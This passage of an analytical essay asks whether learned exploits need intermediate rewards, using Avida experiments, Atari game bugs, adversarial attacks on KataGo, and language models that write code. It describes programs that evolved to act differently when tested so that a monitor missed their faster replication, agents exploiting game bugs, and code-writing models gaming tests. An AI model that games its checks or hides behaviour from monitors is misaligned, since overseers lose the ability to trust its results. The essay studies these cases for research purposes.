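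Only 13 of the 45 improvements introduced a function that the parent lacked, and six of those also lost a simpler function. The other 32 must have made copying more efficient, because fitness in Avida depends only on the rewards for computing and the efficiency of copying. The path was therefore far less regular than one would expect from the table of rewards. Nearly half of its steps left fitness unchanged, and about one in six lowered it.

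Fifteen of the 18 downhill steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, and they may have persisted because a helpful mutation arose soon afterwards in the same program. Two others reduced fitness by more than half. One of these two disrupted copying, and the next mutation on the lineage repaired the damage.

The other large loss came at step 110, when a mutation destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND. Only two programs ever had this genotype, and one of them produced the first program that could compute EQU. To test whether the mutation had contributed to EQU or had only preceded it by chance, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in that first EQU program. The program could no longer compute EQU, which showed that the harmful mutation was necessary in that program and that the lineage had crossed a fitness valley.

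Losing NAND halved the organism's running time. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied running time by 32, but destroyed AND, which divided it by 4, so the net effect was an eightfold increase. Together, the two mutations quadrupled the original running time, leaving aside any change in copying efficiency.

The reward for NAND was one of the rewards that made EQU reachable, but it also caused the drop in fitness at step 110. Without it, destroying NAND would have lowered the program's fitness little or not at all, and this part of the path would have been closer to a plateau.

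A rough calculation shows that a population could cross a valley of this width. Each instruction has a 0.0025 probability of being miscopied, and there are 25 possible replacements, so a particular substitution occurs about once in 10,000 copies. A population of 3,600 that evolves for 16,000 generations produces about 57 million offspring. If the rest of the genome stayed the same, about 5,700 of them would have a particular harmful substitution. A program with half the normal fitness leaves about one descendant in total before its line dies out, so there would be roughly 5,700 chances for a particular second substitution to complete the pair, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successes is about 0.6 per run.

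If two harmful substitutions had to come before the useful one, the expected number would fall by another factor of roughly 10,000. Populations of this size should therefore cross valleys with one deep intermediate step, through the stochastic tunnelling that Weissman and colleagues analysed, but they should seldom cross valleys with two.

The finished program had 60 instructions, and when Lenski and colleagues disabled them one at a time, EQU failed in 35 cases. Of those 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions. Twenty-seven had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of these were already there before EQU worked. The last search step therefore had to supply only one missing instruction, even though a program with 35 necessary instructions can look impossible for a blind search to assemble.

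The other successful populations took very different routes. EQU appeared after 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough. The final step was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation in the other four. The parent of the first program with EQU already computed four to eight of the simpler functions.

In five of the 23 populations, the step just before EQU had lowered fitness. Reversing that step destroyed EQU in three of the five, including the lineage described above. EQU probably depended on a harmful mutation in more than three populations, because Lenski and colleagues tested only the last step before EQU this way, and earlier harmful mutations could also have been necessary.

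### Forbidding harmful mutations

A lineage may include a harmful mutation that it needed at the time, even if the population would soon have found another route without it. In the doctoral thesis *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, Covert (2010) investigated this by preventing harmful mutations from entering the population.

The software ran each mutated offspring on a separate test processor, compared its fitness with its parent's, and removed the mutation if it was harmful. Each condition had 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, which evolved for about 45,000 generations. Genomes had a fixed length of 50 instructions. A quarter of all offspring received a mutation, or 0.005 mutations per instruction. Each mutation changed a single instruction, which ruled out double mutations that could have crossed a fitness valley in one step.

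Removing a class of mutations has side effects. If the software restores the parent's version, fewer mutations enter the population. If it draws another mutation, the total stays the same but a larger share are lethal. Covert tried both methods, along with one that also replaced lethal mutations and two that ignored fitness losses of less than 1%. Under all five, median final fitness was significantly lower than in the unrestricted populations. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, drew the same conclusion, that some harmful mutations had helped the unrestricted populations cross fitness valleys.

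However, in each of the five conditions, at least one population did as well as the best unrestricted one. Routes to high fitness without any harmful step therefore existed, but most populations did not find them in the time available.

Removing neutral mutations also reduced median fitness in all five versions of that experiment, significantly in three. When Covert removed both neutral and harmful mutations, the populations hardly adapted. This would be expected if they started from an ancestor like the one Lenski and colleagues used, in which no single mutation could produce a function.

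Covert then looked for the mutations responsible for the difference. The lineages of the 50 unrestricted populations contained 22,263 mutations, of which 626 reduced fitness by more than 1% when they appeared. In 36 of these cases, a later mutation turned the loss into a benefit, and the original mutation was still present at the end. For each of the 36, Covert started 20 new populations from the program with the harmful mutation and 20 from its parent, and let them evolve for 20,000 updates (about 3,600 generations) with no further harmful mutations.

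In 11 of the 36 comparisons, the populations that started with the harmful mutation ended up significantly fitter than the parent's populations. In the other 25, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a blog post about the 2013 paper, Covert calls the 11 mutations necessary, but the reruns support a slightly weaker claim, that the parent's populations did worse over a few thousand generations without harmful mutations. Some might have caught up later.

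In one especially clear case among the 11, the harmful mutation reduced fitness by 9%, and a later mutation added EQU and multiplied fitness by eight. All 20 new populations that started with the harmful mutation evolved EQU, while none of the 20 that started from the parent without it did. The EQU mutation alone cut the parent's fitness by 99%.

Covert also ran the parent's populations with harmful mutations allowed. EQU then evolved in 13 of 20 populations, always through a harmful mutation. Nine took the original route. Three took a route that began with a smaller loss (5%) but needed three mutations instead of two. One took an even longer route.

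Two mutations before the harmful one, the lineage had acquired a change that made copying faster, and the harmful mutation undid it. Selection had rewarded the faster copying because it raised fitness immediately, but the change also made EQU harder to reach. A rewarded step can thus lead away from an exploit as well as towards it, and the search may later have to lose that reward to reach the exploit.

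Another of the 36 cases shows that a fitness valley in a lineage may not have been necessary. The program was two mutations away from EQU, and the first mutation cut fitness by about 4% in one order but had no effect on it in the other. Covert reran evolution from this program 50 times with all mutations allowed, and EQU evolved 49 times. The populations took the neutral order 21 times, the harmful order 19 times, and other routes nine times. The complete lineage of any of those 19 populations would include the valley but not show that a neutral path of the same length was available.

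Covert and colleagues also found that raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or eliminated the benefit of harmful mutations, while allowing programs to recombine did not. The mutation rate probably matters because at low rates a harmful mutation usually dies out before a second mutation makes it beneficial, and at high rates too many other mutations damage the program first.

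Together with the 2003 study, these experiments suggest that evolution in Avida crosses short valleys but relies on rewards for most steps. The valleys that researchers examined closely had one or a few unrewarded steps, in lineages with dozens or hundreds of mutations. An exploit of unknown origin could plausibly have followed a similar mixed path, in which most of its parts earned rewards earlier and the last two or three came together without one.

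### How much a stepping stone has to pay

Nelson and Sanford, who worked at Rainbow Technologies and Cornell University's horticulture department, object that Avida's rewards are far larger than anything common in nature. Multiplying all nine rewards together gives a factor of more than 33 million. In their experiments, populations given the usual rewards became about 20 million times as fit in 10,000 generations, whereas laboratory populations of *E. coli* evolved to grow roughly 48% faster over a similar number of generations.

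They therefore gave all nine functions the same, much smaller reward, and repeated the experiment with eight values of that reward, using 20 populations for each. They counted a function as evolved if at least half of the programs could compute it at the end.

- With a reward of 7.5% or less, no function evolved. Functions that had already evolved under the usual rewards also disappeared.
- At about 20%, half of the functions evolved.
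- At 25%, an average of 5.8 of the nine evolved.

Nelson and Sanford conclude that selection in Avida cannot act on mutations with a benefit of about 7.5% to 10% or less, and that random drift determines whether these mutations spread. Their measurements are useful, but drift is probably not the main reason for the threshold. According to the formula they quote, drift should dominate only when a benefit is smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. If N were 3,600, this would be about 0.014%, several hundred times smaller than the threshold they found.

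Mutation offers a better explanation. Suppose that a function gives its carriers an advantage s, and that a fraction u of their offspring lose it through copying errors. While carriers are rare, their share of the population changes by a factor of (1 + s)(1 − u) per generation, so the function can spread only if this is greater than 1. If it does spread, it settles at a share of about

p = [(1 + s)(1 − u) − 1] / s

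*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) puts the minimum for AND at nine working instructions. Nelson and Sanford used a copying error rate of 0.0075 per instruction, so about 6.6% of offspring would lose a function that needs nine instructions. The function would then need an advantage of about 7% to spread and about 15% to reach half the population. Both figures are close to what Nelson and Sanford observed, even though the calculation leaves out drift.

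With the error rate Lenski and colleagues used, 0.0025, the same calculation gives about 2% and 5%. The threshold therefore seems to depend on how quickly errors destroy a behaviour, and should differ between systems. Nelson and Sanford tested a lower mutation rate only with the usual large rewards, so they did not check whether it would lower the threshold.

Their criticism limits what Avida can show about biology, where benefits are usually small. It affects the removal test less, because that test measures only whether this search needed these rewards. Functions also evolved when rewards were far smaller than usual, although Nelson and Sanford do not report how often EQU was among them. Lenski and colleagues anticipated a related complaint, that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function whose simpler relatives were useful. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful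 intermediates, and that the runs without them failed, as the theory predicts.

A reward for part of an exploit therefore has to be large enough for the search to keep the behaviour that earned it. In hide-and-seek, if a seeker had half learned to ride a box and this let it see a hider for one extra step in every hundred games, it would gain an average of 0.02 points per game, far less than its score could vary between games. Training might easily lose such a behaviour before it improved.

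### Rewards that change where the search can go next

Removing or reversing a reward does not always make a difficult behaviour harder to find. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* compares Avida populations that evolved with a reward for EQU with others that evolved with the same reward plus a penalty for AND. When both groups were measured without the penalty, those that had evolved with it were fitter. One hypothesis in the paper is that the penalty removed a fitness valley, so populations that had to give up AND could climb steadily to a higher peak, while those rewarded only for EQU got stuck on a lower one.

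Similarly, a designer who penalises part of an exploit might unexpectedly make the exploit easier to reach. This could happen if that part also belongs to an ordinary strategy that keeps the learner away from the exploit, because the penalty might push the learner to abandon that strategy.

Past rewards can also affect a search after they have stopped. Kumawat and colleagues evolved Avida populations in an environment that alternated between two states. One state rewarded three functions and penalised three others, and the other did the reverse. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program from each population, made every version of it with one or two instructions changed (more than three million), and counted how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite state.

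In populations whose environment had never switched, the median count was 1. In those whose environment had switched about every 30 generations, the median was about 45,800, or 1.5% of all the versions tested. When the rewarded functions changed at random instead of alternating, the median was 16. Kumawat and colleagues conclude that lineages in the alternating environment had settled near a boundary between the two sets of abilities, where one or two mutations could move them from one set to the other.

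The number of search steps a learner needs to reach an exploit therefore depends on the learner's history as well as on the exploit. A program that had never computed the second set of three functions would need many mutations to replace the first set with it, but these programs needed only one or two.

A removal test should therefore start from a learner that has never received the intermediate rewards. If an experimenter switches them off in a trained learner and the exploit then appears, the result shows only that the last part of the path didn't need them. The earlier rewards may already have brought the learner within a step or two of the exploit.

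### The programs that played dead

Charles Ofria, a co-author of both the 2003 study and the 2013 paper, also encountered a true exploit in Avida, which Lehman and colleagues describe. He wanted to study how populations cope with frequent mutations, without ever-faster replication confusing the results. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

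Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test never detected that they replicated faster in the real population.

The exploit has two parts, a disguise (stopping when the test inputs appear) and a gain in speed, for instance from computing a rewarded function. The table below shows the reward each would have earned, inferred from the rules because Lehman and colleagues do not give the scores of the programs' ancestors.

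| New mutant | Result of the test | Replication in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in speed only | Faster than its parent, so deleted | None |
| Disguise only | No replication, so kept | About the same as its parent |
| Both | No replication, so kept | Faster than its parent |

The gain in speed could not come before the disguise, because the test would have eliminated it. The disguise alone was probably close to neutral, so it could come first. It gave no advantage until a gain in speed followed, but then it protected that gain and every later one. On this reading, the programs crossed a plateau in fitness to reach the disguise, and their fitness then rose with each gain in speed. Recognising the inputs without reacting to them would also have been neutral, apart from the running time of the extra instructions.

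However, the disguise was neutral only if it was accurate. Suppose a program stops whenever certain bits of its input match those in the test, and inputs in the real population are random. A program that checks one bit would also stop in half of its real lifetimes and lose half its fitness, while one that checks eight bits would lose about 0.4%. If the disguise evolved one bit at a time, it would therefore have started in a deep fitness valley. A mutation that made the program respond to an entire number at once would have avoided the valley.

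There may also have been a route whose first step was rewarded. A mutation could let a program compute NOT only when a certain bit of its input is 1. If that bit is 0 in the test, the mutant looks no faster than its parent and survives. In the population, it doubles its running time in half of its lifetimes, for an average gain of 50%. Stopping altogether could have evolved later as a disguise that hid other improvements too. The published account therefore does not show whether the path was a short plateau or a slope.

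Ofria's first repair was to give the test environment random inputs like those in the population. The programs then evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. It is easier to tell whether the path to this version of the exploit was rewarded. A mutant that computes NOT with probability q has a 1 − q chance of appearing no faster in the test. If it survives, it receives on average 1 + q times its parent's running time. With q = 0.1, it passes nine times out of ten and gains 10%. With q = 0.5, it passes half the time and gains 50%. Because the system tested programs only when they mutated, a survivor's exact copies kept the gain without being tested again. Partial versions of this exploit therefore brought an immediate benefit, so the path to it was probably rewarded along the way.

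Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Running the same populations without the deletion rule could still settle how the first disguise arose. Hiding from the test would then bring no advantage, and one could check at intervals how many programs stopped replicating when given the old test inputs. If such programs still appeared regularly, mutation and drift would be enough to explain the disguise. If they appeared only with the rule in place, something about the rule must have rewarded an early version of the disguise.

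## Checking what the training set-up supplied: Atari games and Go

Lenski and colleagues could remove the intermediate rewards in Avida because they had chosen them all. In many other systems, the learner gets help that nobody lists as a reward for the exploit. The game's ordinary points may reward the first half of the exploit. Training may start in a situation where the exploit is only a few actions away, or against an opponent so weak that a crude version of the exploit wins. Someone who checks only whether the designers rewarded the exploit itself can then mistake the path for an unrewarded one.

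### Q\*bert and the level that never ended

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, scoring points by changing their colour and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games with a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. It resembles the method of Salimans and colleagues but learns only from the best copies:

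1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add random noise to the roughly 1.7 million parameters of each.
2. Play one game with each copy and rank the copies by score.
3. Average the noise of the best 50, giving more weight to higher ranks, and add the result to the current network.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran this three times with the same settings. After the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, the three networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points over 30 test games each. The best network had found a bug: it completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers do not know why the game does this.

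The same network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in a random wait of up to 30 actions at the start. Its average score of 263,000 is therefore not close to its score in any single game. Eight scores of about 970,000 and 22 of about 6,000 would give this average.

The network had earned points all the way to the bug, because Q\*bert awards them for hopping on new platforms. Finding the last part, the right pattern of hops, may have taken very few search steps. The hops looked random, but the network always chose the action it rated highest. A small change to its parameters could alter hundreds of hops at once, and each round of training tried 798 such changes.

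A copy that triggered the bug would have ranked at or near the top of its round. The best copy's noise gets about 8% of the total weight regardless of its winning margin, so a single success had little effect on training. But if the bug occurred in 1% of games, about eight copies would trigger it in each round and together get 44% of the weight. Fairly rare successes could therefore steer the training, although some would have resulted more from the wait at the start than from the noise.

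Each run had time for thousands of updates at most, or several million games, so the first success can't have been much rarer than one in several million. Only one run in three ended with a network that used the bug, so success probably wasn't common either. Reward probably rose up to the end of the first level and then reached a short plateau, which one run crossed by luck. This is an inference that Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test.

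In the second exploit, the network collected some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed it and died. The network lost a life by jumping, but according to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one. The network kept repeating this cycle.

Every part here seems to have been rewarded. The enemy follows the player anyway, so the network only had to make the player jump at the right moment. A single well-timed jump scored points, and each repetition scored more. A badly timed jump wasted a life, but a weak player soon loses its lives anyway. Even if the lives lasted for some other reason, such as a fault in how the game counts them, the first kill would still have scored points on its own.

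Two decisions about the set-up made this exploit more valuable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let an episode continue after the first death to allow strategies that span several lives. Otherwise, the network could not have repeated the cycle. They also used the game's points unchanged. Some researchers clip rewards to a common size, which would have made killing an enemy worth no more than changing the colour of a platform.

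The same method did badly when it had to give up points before it could improve. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right until the oxygen ran out. These runs never learned to surface for air, which interrupts the shooting and raises the score only later. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum that is easy to reach and probably hard to leave. This makes it less likely that the method got past a large drop in score in Q\*bert.

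### Montezuma's Revenge and the reappearing key

Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, gives rewards much more rarely. The player explores chambers and collects keys and treasure. The first reward is for a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

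They avoided this problem by changing where training began. They first recorded themselves playing a 15-minute game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent started every episode from a saved moment near the end of this recording and learned to play from there. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point to the end, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier. This continued until the agent could play from the beginning.

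As in the rock-paper-scissors example, working backwards leaves only one new choice to learn at a time. In a toy problem called the blind cliff walk, the agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row to earn a reward at the end, and one mistake sends it over the cliff and back to the start. Random play from the beginning succeeds about once in 2ᴺ attempts. If the starting point instead begins next to the reward and moves back one step at a time, the agent needs only about two attempts from each new starting point.

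The table assumes that the agent remembers a correct action after one success.

| Correct actions needed | Attempts from the beginning | Attempts with restarts | Game steps with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 65 |
| 20 | 1 million | 40 | 230 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 80 | 860 |

Doubling the length of the path doubles the number of attempts but roughly quadruples the number of game steps, because later attempts also replay everything the agent has already learned. This probably explains why OpenAI's blog post *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) says that learning time grows linearly with the length of the path, while Salimans and Chen's paper says it grows quadratically. In the paper's cliff-walk experiment, the number of steps grew quadratically when restarts were used and exponentially when they were not.

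The trained agent scored 74,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge. It mostly followed the recording but picked up more diamonds, and at one point it collected a key that had reappeared, which let it take a different route. OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes that accompany the code, attributes the key's return to a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console. Salimans and Chen's paper calls it a feature of the game that they had not known about, in which the key comes back after enough time has passed. If the paper is right, the agent found an unplanned shortcut and did not exploit a bug.

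Either way, the restarts were probably the main reason the agent learned the new route. A saved moment includes the game's internal clock, so an agent that started shortly before the key was due didn't have to survive the preceding minutes. By then it had also learned to play the rest of the game from later starting points, so it could use the new route. The rule for moving the starting point required only a comparable score, so the agent could depart from the recording. Training also barely discounted later rewards. With the settings in OpenAI's notes, a reward kept half its value after roughly 700 to 7,000 actions, so rewards that came long after the agent collected the key still counted.

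Results without restarts support this reading. According to *Go-Explore*, standard algorithms scored 2,500 points or less in this game and never completed the first level, even with 22 billion frames of play. Salimans and Chen used about 50 billion frames and a different network, so this comparison is only a rough substitute for testing their agent without restarts. But an agent that can't finish the first level is unlikely to discover what happens to a key much later in the game.

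It is also unclear how often the method would find the key again. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and Salimans and Chen lacked the resources to measure how results varied between runs. Some runs failed, and the successful one had to be restarted halfway through from a saved version of the network. The finished policy was also fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

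### Archives and rewards for being different

Unlike Salimans and Chen's agent, which followed a route that people had demonstrated, Go-Explore finds its own route by storing the situations it reaches and returning to them to explore further. In its simplest version for Montezuma's Revenge, the program shrinks the screen to an 11-by-8-pixel greyscale image and treats two situations as different if their images differ. From each stored situation, it explores for 100 time steps, usually repeating its previous action and otherwise choosing one at random. This exploration phase uses no neural network, yet 57 of 100 runs completed the first level.

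In 51 of the 57 runs, the highest-scoring route also used a bug. The last room of the level contains gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game normally moves the player on after a while. A particular sequence of actions, known as the "treasure room curse", prevents this, and gems keep appearing.

An exploit that recurs this often was easy to reach in this set-up, though it might not be in another. Once the archive contained a situation in the treasure room, the program could return there repeatedly and try another burst of random actions without replaying the level. Any burst that triggered the bug led to more gems, and the program replaced a stored route whenever it found a higher-scoring one to the same situation. In a second version, the designers gave the program the level number and made it prioritize situations on the highest level reached so far, and those runs spent less time on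 the bug.

Pitfall, a third Atari game, has something close to a true valley. It has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so until an agent finds treasure, exploring scores worse than staying put. Standard algorithms learned to stand still or to move back and forth near the start. When the designers defined situations by the player's position and room number, Go-Explore reached all 255 rooms, and the policies trained on its routes averaged about 59,000 points. With the shrunken screen images alone, it reached about 22 rooms and found no reward. The archive got the search across the valley only when people had chosen which features distinguished one situation from another.

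Restoring saved states, instead of replaying the actions that led to them, also helped by cutting the number of simulated steps at least tenfold, according to the 2019 paper. A critical blog post from November 2018, also titled *Go-Explore*, points out that the method's second phase, which trains a policy, uses the same backward restarts as Salimans and Chen. The 2019 paper argues that relying on resets is reasonable when training happens in a simulator.

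Novelty search adds a payment for difference itself. In its usual form, it scores a candidate x by how far its behaviour is from the k most similar behaviours on record, y₁ to yₖ:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · (d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, yₖ))

The designers choose the distance d. In the arena with the crate and the wall, they might base it on the final positions of the robot and the crate. The first robot to push the crate to the wall earns no reward, but it ends up somewhere new, so selection keeps it. The steps toward the bug then leave the game's own reward unchanged but raise the score that drives the search. Anyone who wants to know whether the search needed a reward at each step has to check the score that drives it.

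Such bonuses have two problems that an archive avoids. First, the bonus for a situation shrinks as the situation becomes familiar to the agent. *Go-Explore* gives the example of an agent placed between two mazes. The agent explores half of the first maze, then switches to the second and uses up the bonuses there. No bonuses remain to lead it back to the unexplored half of the first maze, because it has already used up the ones on the way. Second, the agent has to repeat a long, precise sequence of actions to return to a promising place, and the random variation it needs for exploring keeps disrupting that sequence.

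Even so, bonuses made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that in 2016 an agent given a bonus for rarely visited situations got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, with a top score of 6,600. By the time of the *Go-Explore* paper, the best methods of this kind averaged about 11,500. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that Conti and colleagues added novelty search to an evolution strategy to help it escape local optima like the one in Seaquest. Researchers have also used archives to find faults deliberately, as in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020).

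### A ladder of opponents in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. Like the hide-and-seek agents, it learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of search steps per move.

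In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker learned to draw KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

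It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond human strength. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of work for one standard graphics processor), or 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Training rewarded the attacker for winning whole games, and Wang and colleagues arranged for it to win some at every stage. Within a single game, the plan looks like a valley or a long plateau, because the attacker gains little from the ring until capturing it.

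An untrained network almost always loses to a strong program, so it has hardly any wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore set up a series of 28 increasingly strong opponents for their attacker. The first 11 were versions of KataGo without search, beginning with a small network from early in its training. The other 17 were the strongest version with more and more search, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The attacker moved up when it won more than half of its games against an opponent without search, or more than three quarters against one with search.

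Suppose an attacker that wins half its games against one opponent wins 5% (an invented figure) against the next, stronger one. It then takes 20 games on average to get its first win, which training can build on. An untrained attacker might play the strongest opponent for years without winning.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker with KataGo's method, which also teaches the network to predict things such as which player will own each point of the board. The attacker could therefore learn a little about the game from its defeats, before it could win.

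The ring strategy seems to have come late. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the first saved version of the attacker that could beat the strongest KataGo network playing without search, and it did not yet use rings. The attacker had therefore beaten the earlier opponents in some other way. The ring strategy presumably took over as the opponents searched more and the older strategy stopped working. If so, training started its search for the ring from an attacker that was already winning games against the same network, and early versions of the ring only needed to win slightly more often.

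Wang and colleagues also found that attacks on one version of KataGo did not always work on another. An early attacker that could beat the first network on the ladder did badly against later ones, and the final attacker did badly against the first. The attacker therefore moved from one weakness to another as it climbed the ladder, rather than only practising one trick against stronger opponents.

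### What else steered the attacker

Wang and colleagues had also blocked an easier exploit. Their first attacker, which took only about 20 GPU-days to train, tricked KataGo into passing too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and trained a new attacker, which found the ring. Without the prohibition, training might have stayed with the passing trick.

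The version of KataGo that could not pass had at least two exploitable weaknesses, and the attacker's starting network helped determine which one training found. When Wang and colleagues started the attacker from an early KataGo network instead of a random one, it learned to exploit the ban on passing. It set up standoffs in which whichever player moves first loses stones, and KataGo had to move first because it could not pass. This attacker lost to the ordinary KataGo, which could pass.

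A direct test of the ladder would train a randomly initialized attacker against only the final opponent, with the same computing power. Two less direct comparisons suggest that the attacker doesn't need every opponent on the ladder. Wang and colleagues describe work by Timbers and colleagues, who varied the opponent's search but kept its network fixed. Their attackers beat a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier program, in 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. That opponent was weaker than KataGo at full strength, so the result may not carry over to KataGo.

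In the second comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of defence, then trained an attacker against only the final version. The attacker started from the early saved version that did not use rings, and it still learned a ring strategy. It therefore did not need to practise against the eight intermediate defences, though its starting point came from Wang and colleagues' ladder.

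The attacker also plans, running a tree search with 600 visits before each move and using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. If the search reaches a capture, the attacker can find the moves that lead to it without having learned each one. Its network can then learn from the moves the search selected. The search therefore lets the attacker coordinate several moves, which an undirected search over policies could do only by luck.

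In Tseng and colleagues' tests, the attacker that had skipped the intermediate defences won 81% of its games when it used search during play and 13% when it did not. This does not show whether it could have learned the strategy without search during training. Wang and colleagues' attacker did best with between 128 and 600 search visits, and more visits did not help.

Finally, KataGo could not adapt during the attack. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play tends to find easy exploits and train the program to resist them, so those that remain should be hard to find. Because KataGo stayed fixed, the attacker could keep improving a partly successful trick that a learning opponent might soon have countered.

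The evidence suggests that the ladder of opponents supplied gradual rewards along the path, and that the attacker's own search covered some of the gaps between them. This is still an inference, since it depends on how often the earliest ring attacks won.

People can use the exploit without any of this help. One member of Wang's team, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the weakness before, although KataGo had been widely used since 2019.

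### Defences and renewed attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting some training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. From December 2022, these made up 0.08% of KataGo's games against itself. Salimans and Chen used the same method, but here it was applied to defence. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network with only 32 visits per move.

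The protection did not cover new versions of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker for another 1,150 GPU-days, and it again won nearly half of its games, using a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues then tested later KataGo networks and their own nine-round defence. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo.

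| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest network of 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
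| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions prohibits that capture, and the attacker revives a group that had seemed lost. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training its opponent. The ring attacker in the last row, which was trained separately, took less than 5%.

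Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the network design caused the weakness. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spots may never explore them.

The new rings differ from the old ones mainly in size, position and the stones they enclose. A person would find them all about equally easy to defend against, but a network trained to resist one can still lose to the next. Many variants of the exploit therefore work, and an attacker that starts close to one needs to change little to reach another. The small amount of compute needed for the renewed attacks is weak evidence of how hard the first ring was to find, because several of them started from attackers that could already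 build one.

With added defences, attackers generally needed more computing power for each gain in win rate, and the gift attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more. But none of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested in 2024 withstood a newly trained attacker.

### A checklist for the set-up

The table lists the forms of help to check for before deciding that a learner reached an exploit without any reward on the way. At least one rerun should remove all of them together, as with the intermediate rewards in Avida.

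| Part of the set-up | What to check | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Score components | Which parts of the exploit earn ordinary points, whether the designers clip rewards, and when an episode ends | Remove those points, or end the episode earlier, and retrain |
| Starting states | Whether some episodes begin partway through the exploit, by design or by chance | Start every episode from the normal beginning |
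| Diversity bonuses and archives | Whether the search keeps or rewards a version for being different, and who decided what counts as different | Switch off the bonus or archive, and select on the game's reward alone |
| Opponent schedule | Whether weaker opponents lost to a crude version of the exploit, and whether opponents could adapt | Train against the final opponent from the start |
| Search inside the agent | How far ahead the agent looks, and whether it can predict its opponent's replies | Remove the search during training as well as during play |

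## Checking what the learner already knew: language models that write code

Most of the Atari and Go programs started from random parameters, so they had to learn every part of an exploit during training. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. That text includes computer code and discussions of how software fails. If some of it explains how a test program reports success, the model may be able to write a complete exploit the first time it sees a task.

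A seeker in hide-and-seek had to learn to climb a ramp before it could use one to surf on a box. A language model can write every part of an exploit in a single response, so there may be no earlier policy that could do only half of it. Training may therefore never have passed through the half-finished versions, even though the path from honest code to the exploit might seem to cross a valley of low reward because each part alone would fail the tests. The useful measurement is how often the model produces the complete exploit before it is first rewarded for doing so.

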